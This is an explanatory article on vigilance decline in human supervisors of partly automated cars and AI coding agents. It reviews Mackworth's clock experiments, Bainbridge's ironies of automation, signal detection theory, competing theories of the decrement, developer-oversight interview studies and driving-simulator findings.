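# Vigilance decline in human supervisors of automated vehicles and AI coding agents

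## What does a human supervisor of a car or a coding agent have to do?

A vigilance decrement is a decline in how well a person detects rare events, or a slowing of their responses, during one monitoring session. Psychologists first studied it systematically in the 1940s, after British radar operators on long flights had missed enemy submarines. The problem matters again because many people now watch a machine do a job they used to do themselves. These include people who oversee partly automated cars and software developers who oversee AI coding agents, which plan programming tasks, edit files and run commands with little step-by-step direction. Both groups are supervisors because they watch an automated system, are responsible for noticing its failures, and can step in.

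Researchers know much more about drivers than about developers. Controlled experiments have tracked how well drivers detect hazards over time. The evidence on developers comes mostly from logs, surveys, interviews and short observation studies, which often record what developers said or clicked but seldom count what they missed.

### Watching the road

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the standard scale of driving automation, which sorts features into six levels, from 0 to 5. A Level 0 feature gives warnings or momentary help. At Level 1 the car steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both, but the person in the driver's seat "must constantly supervise" and must steer or brake whenever safety requires. A Level 3 feature drives by itself under limited conditions, and the person must take over when it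 issues a request. Levels 4 and 5 never require a takeover. The level depends on which feature is switched on, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip.

The pure monitoring job appears at Level 2, or partial automation. *Levels of Automation*, a page from the car industry's Alliance for Automotive Innovation, says the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning". Because a warning may not come, the driver has to notice unprompted when the car is about to go wrong. At Level 3, an inattentive driver has some time to get ready before taking over, as CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) points out.

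A driver supervising an automated car has little to do except watch the road for the moment when the car fails to slow for a stopped lorry or follows the wrong lane marking. The driver cannot pause the drive or go back to review what they missed. At 100 km/h the car covers about 28 metres every second, so a driver who notices the lorry two seconds late loses about 56 metres in which to act, and may have had only a second or two to begin with.

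Companies that test automated vehicles, or run them in early service, employ or contract trained safety drivers to sit in the car and oversee it. The company may intend the vehicle to eventually need no human, but until then the safety driver has to watch the road as closely as any Level 2 driver should, for a whole shift.

### Supervising a coding agent

The developer's job is harder to describe because it has many parts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom used agents daily, in July and August 2025. They found four forms of oversight, two of which come before the agent writes any code.

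The first is a priori control, in which the developer limits the agent in advance. One participant kept a deny list of things the agent must never delete, and another maintained a file of base instructions to help the agent understand the project. Others left the default settings alone. The second is co-planning, in which the developer and agent draft a plan and divide the task into small pieces that the developer can test separately. The third is real-time monitoring, in which the developer reads the agent's action log or written reasoning as it works and stops it if it goes wrong. The last is post hoc review, in which the developer reads the changed lines of code, runs tests, tries the feature out, and sometimes asks a second AI model to judge the result.

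These developers rarely monitored the agent in real time. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and the few who did only glanced at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small, so the agent finished quickly and there was little to watch. The developers noticed trouble from rough cues, such as a run taking abnormally long.

Participants paid far more attention when reviewing the code, though they didn't always read all of it. One approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Others skimmed, took a sensible-looking plan as evidence of what the agent had done, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. Participants tended to trust the agent when the material was unfamiliar. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to that developer a month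 earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit". These habits may not be typical, because all 17 participants were experienced and 12 worked at the researchers' own employer, a large technology company.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw their workflow. The researchers started from an older model by the automation theorist Sheridan, who divided the supervision of autopilots and industrial robots into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. The model did not quite fit work with coding agents, and they ended up with seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets.

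Typically, the developer first revises the plan until it is good enough to hand over. The agent can act on plain language, so the plan is also its first instruction. While the agent runs, the developer monitors it (Monitor), waits (Wait), or switches between the two, and then reviews the result (Review). If something is wrong, the developer either explains the problem to the agent (Teach) and goes back to monitoring or waiting, or corrects the code by hand (Manual Fix) and reviews it again. Some developers then record what they learned in instruction files for next time (Update Assets).

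The most useful part of this for anyone interested in attention is the separation of Monitor from Wait, a stage Sheridan's model didn't have. Participants insisted on the separation. While waiting, one planned another task for another agent, and another did other work or watched YouTube.

Park and colleagues also applied their stages to Reddit discussions from May to August 2026. In a first sample of 30 threads, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 were about Review, 74 about Wait and only 73 about Monitor. These counts reflect what developers wrote about and are weak evidence of how they spent their time, but they are consistent with the interviews. Developers also do not necessarily watch agents more when the agents work for longer. Some Reddit users said careful planning let them leave agents alone, in one case "for days without interruption".

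An approval prompt is a request by the agent for permission to act, for example by running a command or deleting a file. Neither study puts approval prompts in a separate category, though the limits that a developer sets beforehand affect how many appear. The prompt comes to the developer, who can usually take as long as needed to answer it. Developers can usually take the time they need for review too, as far as the deadline allows.

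### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying for the Royal Air Force why trained, motivated operators failed to see submarines on their airborne radar. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he recreated the job's conditions in a laboratory. A pointer like a clock hand moved around a blank white surface in regular steps. Occasionally it made a double jump, and the observer's only task, for two hours, was to report these jumps.

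Double jumps came about 12 times per half-hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*, or roughly once in every 150 steps at one step a second. Anyone looking for a double jump could see it, yet people missed more of them as time passed. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies volume on crew workload, reports that detection fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Responses also slowed as the watch went on, as Noyes notes in a short history of the subject.

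Later experimenters confirmed the pattern with many other tasks. In much of that work the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Researchers still disagree about why it happens, in particular whether people get worse at seeing the signals or become more reluctant to report what they see.

The clock experiment shows that time alone can reduce detection, even on an easy task with willing people. The fall was 10 percent, far short of a complete failure to detect the signal. The experiment doesn't measure how large the effect would be on a motorway or in front of a code editor. Its observers had nothing else to do and no machine to rely on, so they looked for the signal themselves, while a car's supervisor watches a system that already handles most events correctly.

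### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why engineers keep creating jobs of this kind. She was writing about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from the flight deck. A designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

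People are bad at monitoring automation. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If an alarm does the watching, somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators will not monitor a system properly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check in real time that a plant's computer is following its rules, because it was installed to make decisions faster and better than they can. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

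Taking over is no easier, partly because manual skill fades without practice. An operator who has been controlling the process by hand also knows its current state, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge mentions operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching must act immediately, with very little information, in a situation that is probably abnormal.

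The clock data show a decline but no cut-off, so they don't fully support her half-hour limit. The rest of her argument still holds. Strauch (2017), a retired US National Transportation Safety Board employee, concluded in the retrospective *Ironies of Automation* that the problems were still unresolved three and a half decades later.

The argument applies more strongly to the driver than to the developer. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response would do, and that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the process. A Level 2 car on a motorway can fail that fast, whereas a developer can normally leave faulty code unmerged and think about it overnight. But developers can also lack a clear picture of the system's current state. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues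 interviewed called their own understanding of agent-written code "very surface level" and had needed a long time to change something as small as a font size.

### Six different lapses

At least six different things can lead people to say that a supervisor who missed a failure "wasn't paying attention", and they require different evidence.

The vigilance decrement depends on how long a person has been on watch. The same person catches less in minute 35 than in minute 5, and recovers after a break. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports Mackworth's finding that a half-hour rest, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

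Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually after it has worked well. Bainbridge gave an early description of it, in which a long smooth run lulls an operator. Complacency can build up over months and be fully present in the first minute of a session. People often forget that they can't call a supervisor complacent without some idea of how often the system fails and how serious its failures are.

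Habituation is narrower. A person responds less to a particular prompt or warning the more times they have encountered it. A driver can stop reacting to a chime, or a developer to a dialog box, while staying alert to everything else.

Passive fatigue is a state of tiredness and disengagement caused by monotony and having little to do. It may well cause a vigilance decrement, which is a decline in the share of failures the supervisor detects, so the two often occur together. But finding that a driver is drowsy does not by itself show that the driver is detecting fewer failures.

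Distraction means that attention has shifted to something else, such as a phone, a second agent or a daydream. It can happen in the first minute. Klein and Feltmate treat it as a separate cause of misses and warn that it is hard to recognise in the data. A person who looks away for part of a watch reports fewer real signals and raises fewer false alarms, which can look like a change in eyesight or caution in the usual statistics.

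The last one is hardly a lapse, because the supervisor decides to check less knowingly and for a reason. It is hard to distinguish from complacency, and experts can disagree about which they are seeing in the same transcripts. When Dhanorkar and colleagues analysed the shortcuts that developers in their study used in review, one researcher at first saw risky habits and another saw ways of coping. They eventually agreed to describe the shortcuts as "imperfect-yet-necessary".

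### Three cases

Suppose a driver using partial automation fails to notice a stopped car ahead 35 minutes into a drive. This one miss can't establish a vigilance decrement, even though the timing suggests one, because a decrement is a decline in the rate at which the driver notices hazards. As an invented example, suppose a fresh driver notices 90 hazards out of 100, and by minute 35 this has dropped by a tenth, as on Mackworth's clock, to 81. The driver now misses 19 hazards, but would have missed 10 of those even when fresh. The decrement therefore explains 9 of the 19 misses, or fewer than half.

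Different evidence would point to the other explanations. A cabin camera could show a phone in the driver's hand, which would suggest distraction, or drooping eyelids, which would suggest drowsiness. Complacency is the better guess if the driver has commuted with the system for two years and looks away as often in minute 3 as later in the drive. Isolating the effect of time on task requires repeated hazards at different points in a drive, and preferably a comparison with manual driving.

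When a developer clicks through the fortieth prompt, the most likely explanation is that they have habituated to the prompts and read them less carefully, much like Bainbridge's operators with their logbooks. This isn't a failure of detection in the ordinary sense, since the prompt was on the screen and the agent was waiting. If the developer read a different-looking prompt properly, that would support this explanation.

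The count of forty is not enough to identify the problem, though. If the prompts came within an hour, tiredness or a decrement could also contribute. A decrement happens within a session by definition, so it could not explain forty prompts spread over three weeks. If the developer has stopped reading because the agent has been right all month, complacency is involved. And if all forty prompts are requests to run the same harmless test inside a sealed-off environment, approving them at a glance may be reasonable, in which case the settings probably need fixing.

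A developer who skips the review of a throwaway script is making a deliberate decision. One developer in the interviews was content to let the agent "just run wild" on a prototype built for a demonstration, which was reasonable because little was at stake. Any survey that groups all unreviewed code together wrongly counts such decisions as vigilance failures.

The decision can still be a bad one. The script may end up in a real product, or the developer may have judged the wrong risk. Sloppy code in a disposable file does no harm, but an agent with unrestricted permissions can damage things outside that file. Several developers in the interviews relaxed both their scrutiny of the code and the limits on the agent when working on prototypes. That would be an error of judgement, which a rested, fully alert person can make just as easily.

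### Where the developer's work resembles the clock

Hemmerich and colleagues define vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. Their example is driving down a long, straight, nearly empty highway. They classify driving in rush-hour city traffic as sustained attention, which demands more active processing. By these definitions, a Level 2 driver on a quiet motorway is doing almost as pure a vigilance task as Mackworth's. Applying them to a developer requires looking at the different parts of the day separately.

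| Task | How the thing to judge appears | Who or what sets the pace | How long it can be inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mackworth's clock | Without notice, about 1 step in 150 | The clock | A moment |
| Driving at Level 2 | Often without notice | Traffic and the car | Often a second or two |
| Watching an agent run | Without notice, in a moving log | The agent | The log remains, but a command may already have run |
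| Answering an approval prompt | The agent stops and asks | The developer | Until the developer answers |
| Reviewing finished code | The developer opens the changes | The developer, within a deadline | As long as the developer likes |

Watching an agent run is the part of a developer's work most like a vigilance task, because the log moves at the agent's speed, nearly all of it is fine, and a bad command looks much like a good one. It is also what developers do least. Developers in the Wait stage aren't monitoring the agent, so their vigilance can't decline. Planning, teaching the agent, fixing code by hand and updating instruction files may be tiring, but they are active work and don't consist of waiting for a rare signal.

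Code review falls in between. *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that people miss signals on a watch partly because the signals are brief, and that detection improves with duration up to about four seconds. A faulty line of code stays in place for as long as the reviewer wants to look. But if it is a silent defect, an error that the available automatic checks do not reveal, it looks like every other line. Developers in the interviews also complained that they have to reread the code each time the agent fixes something, in case it has changed something else. By the fourth pass most of the lines are familiar and correct, new mistakes are rare, and reviewing becomes much more like the clock task. Neither study measured whether detection drops by then. Park and colleagues' sessions were long enough for a decrement to appear, but the developers brought their own tasks, and nobody planted errors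 to count how many they caught.

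## Why do people miss more as a watch goes on?

Mackworth's observers missed more double jumps after half an hour. They may have become worse at telling a double jump from a single one. They may have seen the jumps as well as ever but wanted to be surer before reporting one. Or they may have stopped looking for a few seconds at a time. Psychologists can't distinguish these explanations by counting misses alone, so they also count false alarms (normal events that a person wrongly reports as failures) and analyse both counts with signal detection theory.

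### Signal detection theory

Each event gives an observer some evidence that something is wrong, but the amount varies, so a normal event sometimes looks suspicious and a real failure sometimes looks harmless. If a researcher could plot the evidence from thousands of normal events, it would form a bell curve, and the evidence from real failures would form a second one further to the right. The curves usually overlap, and no observer can judge every event in the overlap correctly.

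As Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate*, the observer sets a cutoff and reports a failure whenever the evidence for one exceeds it. Reporting a real failure is a hit, not reporting it is a miss, and reporting a normal event as a failure is a false alarm. A driver who brakes for a stopped lorry that the car has not detected scores a hit, and one who brakes when the car was about to slow down anyway raises a false alarm. A developer raises a false alarm by rejecting a command or a line of code that was fine.

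Two numbers then describe the observer. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the point halfway between the curves. A c of zero favours neither answer, and a positive c means that the person needs more evidence before reporting a failure. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

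d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve. z(0.90) is 1.282, because 90 percent of a bell curve lies below a point 1.282 standard deviations above its centre. The result is negative for proportions under one half; for example, z(0.05) is −1.645.

These formulas assume that the two curves have the same width and that a person can place all the evidence on a single scale. MITRE's review of vigilance research, *Lessons lost the watching*, calls the second assumption questionable. A single scale reasonably describes how people judge the brightness of a flash, but it fits code review less well because a developer can distrust a function for several unrelated reasons.

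### One miss rate with three causes

Suppose a supervisor starts a shift with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. Then d′ is 1.282 + 1.645, or 2.93, and c is 0.18. Later in the shift the hit rate falls to 0.75, so the supervisor misses 25 percent of failures instead of 10 percent.

If the supervisor has only become stricter, d′ is still 2.93. Since z(0.75) is 0.674, z(F) must be 0.674 − 2.927, or about −2.25, which corresponds to a false alarm rate of 0.012. If the supervisor has only lost sensitivity, c is still 0.18, which gives a false alarm rate of 0.15. If the supervisor instead lapses completely on one event in six and reports nothing during a lapse, both rates fall by a sixth, the hit rate from 0.90 to 0.75 and the false alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.042.

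| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ from the formula | c from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Later, stricter criterion only | 0.75 | 0.012 | 2.93 | 0.79 |
| Later, lower sensitivity only | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Later, lapses on a sixth of events | 0.75 | 0.042 | 2.41 | 0.53 |

The lapsing supervisor is as able and as cautious as before when paying attention, but the formulas give a lower d′ and a higher c, as if the supervisor had become less able and more cautious. Another supervisor who really had changed in these ways could produce exactly the same hit and false alarm rates. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologists Jerison and Pickett pointed to decisions not to attend as a cause of misses as early as 1963.

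The three causes have different remedies. If a supervisor is too reluctant to report failures, an employer could tell them how often the system really fails, or make reporting less disruptive, for instance by letting a developer flag a line without blocking the whole change. A supervisor who has lost sensitivity needs failures that are easier to see, or a slower pace of events. One who has stopped looking needs a break, a shorter shift or a colleague, and won't benefit from a clearer display.

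The wrong remedy can make things worse. If the employer urges the supervisor with a d′ of 1.71 to report more often, the hit rate can return to 0.90, but the false alarm rate would rise to about 0.33, meaning the supervisor would stop the machine on about one in three normal events.

It is hard to identify the cause from a single shift. With 1,000 normal events, this supervisor would raise about 50 false alarms at the starting rate, 12 after becoming stricter, 150 after losing sensitivity and 42 with lapses in attention. Chance could easily explain the difference between 50 and 42. If the shift also included 20 real failures, hits would fall from 18 to 15, which could also be due to chance.

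### Does sensitivity really fall?

Psychologists have disagreed about this since they first applied signal detection theory to vigilance. At a 1961 symposium, Donald Broadbent said he strongly suspected that performance declined during a watch because people's criteria for reporting a signal changed, while their sensitivity (d′) stayed the same. In 1963, he and Margaret Gregory published experiments in which observers became stricter but no less sensitive. The same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor reported a fall in d′. Their observers raised plenty of false alarms, and d′ fell even in a forced-choice version of the task, where observers must always pick an answer and so reluctance to report can't affect the result.

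Klein and Feltmate follow the dispute through the next half century. One early clue was that the tasks differed in pace. Mackworth and Taylor's observers responded about every 5 seconds, while Broadbent and Gregory's responded about once a minute or less often. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed that d′ falls only when the event rate (the number of events a person must inspect per unit of time) is high and the person must also compare each event with a standard held in memory.

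He tested this with sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. Some listeners had to notice a tone inside a burst of noise, which they could do from each sound alone. Others heard the same tone every time and had to remember its usual loudness to notice when it was slightly louder. Hits and false alarms both declined in all four conditions, as they would if listeners became stricter about what they counted as a signal. Only the listeners who compared loudness at the faster rate also lost sensitivity.

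In 1995 See and colleagues seemed to show that the loss of sensitivity was much more general. They pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions. The average effect size was 0.71, between medium and large by the usual convention.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged this conclusion in 2016. They argued that many modern vigilance tasks are so short or easy that people raise almost no false alarms. Someone who becomes stricter about what to report should raise fewer false alarms, but that number can barely fall when it starts near zero. Hits therefore fall while false alarms stay level, so calculated sensitivity drops.

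An invented example shows how large the error can be. An easy task has a true d′ of 4.5, and the hit rate falls from 0.90 to 0.75 only because the observer becomes stricter. The true false alarm rate drops from about 6 in 10,000 to less than 1 in 10,000, so in a block of 100 normal events the observer will almost certainly raise no false alarms, either early or late in the watch. The formula can't use a rate of zero, so the researcher substitutes a small one, here half a false alarm per 100 events. The calculated d′ then falls by 0.6, from 3.86 early in the watch to 3.25 late in it, although the true d′ stayed at 4.5.

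Some researchers use another measure of sensitivity, A′, partly because they think it makes fewer assumptions, but it has a similar fault. In simulations that Klein and Feltmate describe, A′ fell whenever the observer moved away from a neutral criterion, even though true sensitivity was constant. A measure called Az was less affected by these shifts.

Thomson and colleagues also ran an experiment designed to produce more false alarms. People watched a stream of words and reported any that named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. A second group also saw occasional lures, which named creatures without four legs and appeared as often as the targets. When the researchers analysed every word, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity. When they compared only the targets and the lures, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity did not fall.

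Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues replied in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* (2017) that Thomson and colleagues had misinterpreted earlier research and relied on a nontraditional task. The critics later ran the word task themselves with 130 people in a laboratory, and reported in *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019) that they replicated the original findings when they used nonparametric and corrected measures.

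The arithmetic of the 2016 argument is sound, and it weakens any study that found a loss of sensitivity with almost no false alarms. The argument doesn't prove that the observers in those studies kept their sensitivity, and it can't account for Mackworth and Taylor's results. Klein and Feltmate also think the paper ignores large parts of the older literature, and they reject the idea that sensitivity never declines.

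### Separating the causes with a curve

A hit rate and a false alarm rate are too few measurements to estimate sensitivity, criterion and lapses separately. One solution is to vary how obvious the failures are and plot how often a person reports a failure against the strength of the evidence. This plot, called a psychometric curve, is usually S-shaped, with few reports when the evidence is weak and many when it is strong.

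Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, explain how each cause changes the curve. A stricter criterion shifts it to the right, because the person now needs stronger evidence. A loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top, because somebody who isn't attending misses even the most obvious failures. Guesses during lapses raise the bottom. With simplified notation, their model is:

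p(yes) = (1 − λ) × Φ((x − κ)/τ) + λ × π

Here x is the strength of the evidence, κ is the cutoff, and τ is the amount of random error in the person's judgement. A larger τ means lower sensitivity. The lapse rate is λ, and π is the share of lapses on which the person guesses "yes". The function Φ reverses z, turning a number of standard deviations back into a proportion.

The supervisor who lapses on a sixth of events and reports nothing during a lapse can't have a hit rate above five sixths, even for a lorry parked across the whole lane. The supervisor who has only become stricter would still catch every such lorry and would miss mostly borderline cases. A test made up entirely of borderline cases therefore wouldn't show the clearest difference between the two supervisors.

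McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, applied this method to 99 young adults doing a visual vigilance task, comparing curves from the first and last blocks. They found evidence for all three causes: a stricter cutoff, some loss of sensitivity and more frequent lapses. Reviewing this study and later ones, Gyles and colleagues concluded that the stricter cutoff accounts for most of the fall in detection, and that a real loss of sensitivity may lower the detection rate only slightly.

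Later studies have mostly confirmed the changes in criterion and lapses but not the loss of sensitivity. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (Gyles, 2023) found those changes in an online task. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, found that a stricter criterion and lapses explained most of the decline. Another team fitted curves to data from a large study that had shown a highly significant drop in sensitivity, and found evidence for lapses instead.

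The preprint *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* describes the most demanding of these tests. Its 356 participants judged whether two small marks were further apart than a set distance, making 40 judgements a minute against moving visual noise. The researchers chose these conditions to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but found decisive evidence against one. They also found decisive evidence that participants became stricter, lapsed more and guessed "yes" less often. They reanalysed an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a badly specified model. A second preprint, *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task*, attributes the decline in a different kind of task to stricter criteria, lapses and changed guessing.

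These studies agree closely, but they are not fully independent, since McCarley and Yamani are authors of several. The sessions are also short compared with a working shift. In the model, a lapse is any response that didn't depend on the stimulus, so it isn't always due to inattention. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, for example, attributes such errors to observers trying out alternatives.

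### Why would caution or attention change?

Signal detection theory describes how an observer's responses changed, but not why. The best explanation for the stricter criterion is expectancy. People often begin a watch expecting more signals than will occur, and early on they make more reports than there are signals. As the watch continues, they learn how rare signals are and report less often. A. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this adjustment. An observer who reports less often may therefore have learned something true about the task rather than become tired or careless. Expectancy doesn't explain lapses very well, though, and most theories of the decrement are about why attention fades.

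According to depletion theory, which Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews defended in 2008, watching is hard, stressful work that uses up mental resources faster than the person can replace them, leaving less attention for each event. The best evidence for the theory is that harder tasks often produce a steeper decline and that lack of sleep makes the decline worse. If the theory is right, rest should also help more than a change of task, because only rest lets resources recover. In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) tested this by interrupting a visual watch with either complete rest or other activities, including a different vigilance task, and found that rest helped most.

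The 356-person preprint is a serious problem for depletion theory. If fast, noisy judgements drain the capacity to tell signals from noise, that experiment should have shown it. Some versions of the theory say that depletion causes lapses instead, but other theories predict lapses too, so finding them would not favour depletion. The theory is also rather vague about what the "resources" are. Some researchers identify them with glucose in the brain, but Hemmerich and colleagues point out that low blood sugar has sometimes had no effect on sustained attention.

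According to underload theories, people miss more because the task is monotonous. In the account associated with Ian Robertson and Tom Manly, people come to do the task mindlessly because it is uneventful. Robertson and colleagues built a test around this idea, the Sustained Attention to Response Task. Digits appear one at a time, and the person presses a key for every digit except one, such as 3. Someone responding automatically will press for the 3 as well. People who made more of these errors also had more everyday slips of attention, according to both their own reports and their relatives'. Patients with more severe brain injuries made more errors than those with milder ones. Other evidence for underload is that people report more off-task thoughts as a watch continues, and that more varied or engaging tasks can improve performance.

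Critics object that the digit test measures how well people hold back a routine key press, which they can fail to do even while watching the digits closely. Bedi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the errors reflect a readiness to press, and that the digits are too easy to tell apart for the test to measure vigilance well. The evidence for depletion also counts against underload, because a harder task should keep people engaged but often makes the decline steeper.

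Thomson, Besner and Smilek tried to resolve this conflict in 2015 with resource control theory. They proposed that a person's resources stay constant throughout the watch. In their account, the mind wanders by default, so keeping attention on a task takes executive control, the ability to direct one's thinking towards a goal. As control weakens, more of the same resources go to unrelated thoughts. One study supports this: people whose vigilance declined more also tended to lose more cognitive control, though the correlation was small. *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering differs in arousal and executive vigilance* (Martínez-Pérez, Baxos and colleagues, 2021) also related lapses of control to mind wandering. But a person's general tendency to daydream can't explain why they do worse in minute 30 than in minute 5.

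The theory's weakest part is its claim that control declines. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which executive control did not fall with time on task, and they find the proposed reason for a decline, a drift towards less effortful strategies, rather abstract. Findings on age also fit the theory poorly. Attention and inhibitory control tend to weaken as people get older, so one might expect older adults' attention to decline sooner during a task. *A multimodal analysis of sustained attention in younger and older adults* (Robison, 2022) found that older adults sustained their attention for longer, and the other differences between the groups did not fully explain why. This result fits depletion theory just as poorly if older people have fewer resources to use up.

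According to the opportunity-cost account, people withdraw attention because something else seems more worthwhile. They weigh the benefit of continuing against the value of what else they could be doing, usually without noticing. A long watch in which nothing happens makes the alternatives seem better. The account can explain why rewards improve performance. It also fits a study of people inspecting mammograms, who had a serious reason to keep looking and whose sensitivity did not decline over time. However, people who read scans may also control their own pace, which can improve vigilance by itself.

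Because the weighing is unconscious, researchers can't observe it directly, and they can explain almost any decline afterwards by saying that the drawbacks of continuing must have grown. The effect of rewards also supports the account less than it first appears to, because rewards improve performance only briefly, although the reason to keep watching should last as long as the reward does.

Sleepiness is a simpler possibility, but some evidence suggests it isn't the whole explanation. In *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, 28 people watched four rotating patterns for 30 minutes and reported whenever one fell out of step. Researchers often treat the resting size of the pupil as a sign of general alertness, and the pupil's reaction to an event as a sign of how much effort the person gives it. Only the reaction tracked the decline in performance. This is consistent with people staying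 awake but putting less effort into the task, which nearly all of these theories would predict.

The recent curve studies support expectancy and some form of withdrawn attention, more than a loss of the basic ability to tell signals from noise, as explanations. They can't show whether people withdraw attention because of boredom, weak control or an unconscious choice, since each of these would produce more lapses. Klein and Feltmate doubt that a single theory will be enough and expect several causes to act together, in proportions that vary with the situation.

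### Tasks that depend on reading and judgement

Most of this evidence comes from people looking for small differences in brightness, size or position. A developer following an agent's log has to judge what a command means, and results for such tasks are much less consistent. In experiments from 1984, Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits. Detection fell over time when the signal was a pair that differed by no more than one, but rose when the pair also had to add up to between 4 and 14. Other researchers failed to reproduce the rise, and several found little change in either direction.

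Gyles and colleagues designed a cleaner test. They asked participants to imagine that they were cybersecurity officers, and showed them four three-digit readings of network activity every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes. Normal readings averaged 490 and malicious ones averaged 510, but both varied enough that one reading wasn't enough to tell them apart. Participants had to estimate the average of the four and press a key if it looked malicious. One screen in five was malicious. The researchers excluded people who performed too poorly, which left data from 180.

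The hit rate fell by about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes, too little to be clear evidence of a decline. But by the model's estimates, participants lapsed more often, on about 7 percent of screens instead of 5, and guessed "malicious" less often when they lapsed. Based on those averages, they missed about 3 percent of even the most obvious attacks, up from 1.5 percent. They did not become stricter, and they became more accurate at estimating the average, which offset part of the harm.

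This task is closer to reading an agent's log than watching a clock for double jumps is, and the small decline is mildly encouraging for developers. But 12 minutes is a short watch, and dangerous commands should be much rarer in a real log than the one-in-five rate of targets in this task. The participants also had to judge every screen, whereas a developer can scroll past most of a log without deciding anything.

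*Auditory Vigilance Decrement in Drivers of a Partially Automated Vehicle* (Brooks, 2024), a small pilot, is the only study here that tried to separate the three causes in drivers using partial automation. It assigned nine people to manual or automated driving in a simulator. While they drove, they listened to tones and pressed a button for any above 500 hertz. Neither group showed a vigilance decrement over four five-minute drives. The manual drivers were less accurate and more cautious about reporting tones, perhaps because driving took up some of their attention. With nine people, the study could easily have missed a decline, and it didn't measure whether drivers would notice the car making a mistake.

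## How soon do drivers of partly automated cars start to miss hazards?

In driving simulators, people who supervise a partly automated car start to miss more hazards within about 20 minutes. The main evidence comes from *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) and similar later experiments. These experiments tested whether drivers notice dangers that the car can't detect, which the small pilot study with tones did not.

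### Forty minutes in a simulator

Each participant sat for 40 minutes at the wheel of a simulated car that steered and kept its speed by itself. Other vehicles had stopped at intersections along the road. Most had stopped safely, but a few stuck out into the participant's lane. The automation couldn't detect these, so the participant had to detect them.

Participants' detection of hazards fell steeply as the drive went on, and they responded more slowly to the hazards they did notice. Although they did not have to steer or brake, they rated the job as demanding and stressful and found it hard to stay engaged.

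Greenlee told KTTZ, a public radio station in Texas, that drivers in his team's studies at first detected 80 to 90 percent of hazards, and that detection then dropped by 10 to 40 percent. A driver who started at 85 percent would end up detecting about 75 percent of hazards after the smallest drop and about half after the largest. The smallest drop is about the size of the decline on Mackworth's clock.

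The team later ran a version of the same drive with 60 licensed drivers, whose average age was just under 20, mainly to test the effect of harder monitoring. Detection fell clearly between the first ten minutes and the second, with no significant change after that. Because the researchers averaged over ten-minute blocks, they can't tell whether the decline began in minute 5 or minute 12.

This follow-up was a hard test. The car travelled at 60 miles per hour through fog, and a stopped vehicle appeared every two or four seconds and stayed visible for about a third of a second. Roughly one in 19 of these vehicles was dangerous, so the driver met a hazard every 38 or 75 seconds on average. The dangerous ones stuck out only 38 centimetres into the lane. Real drivers seldom meet hazards that often, and they usually have longer to look at each one.

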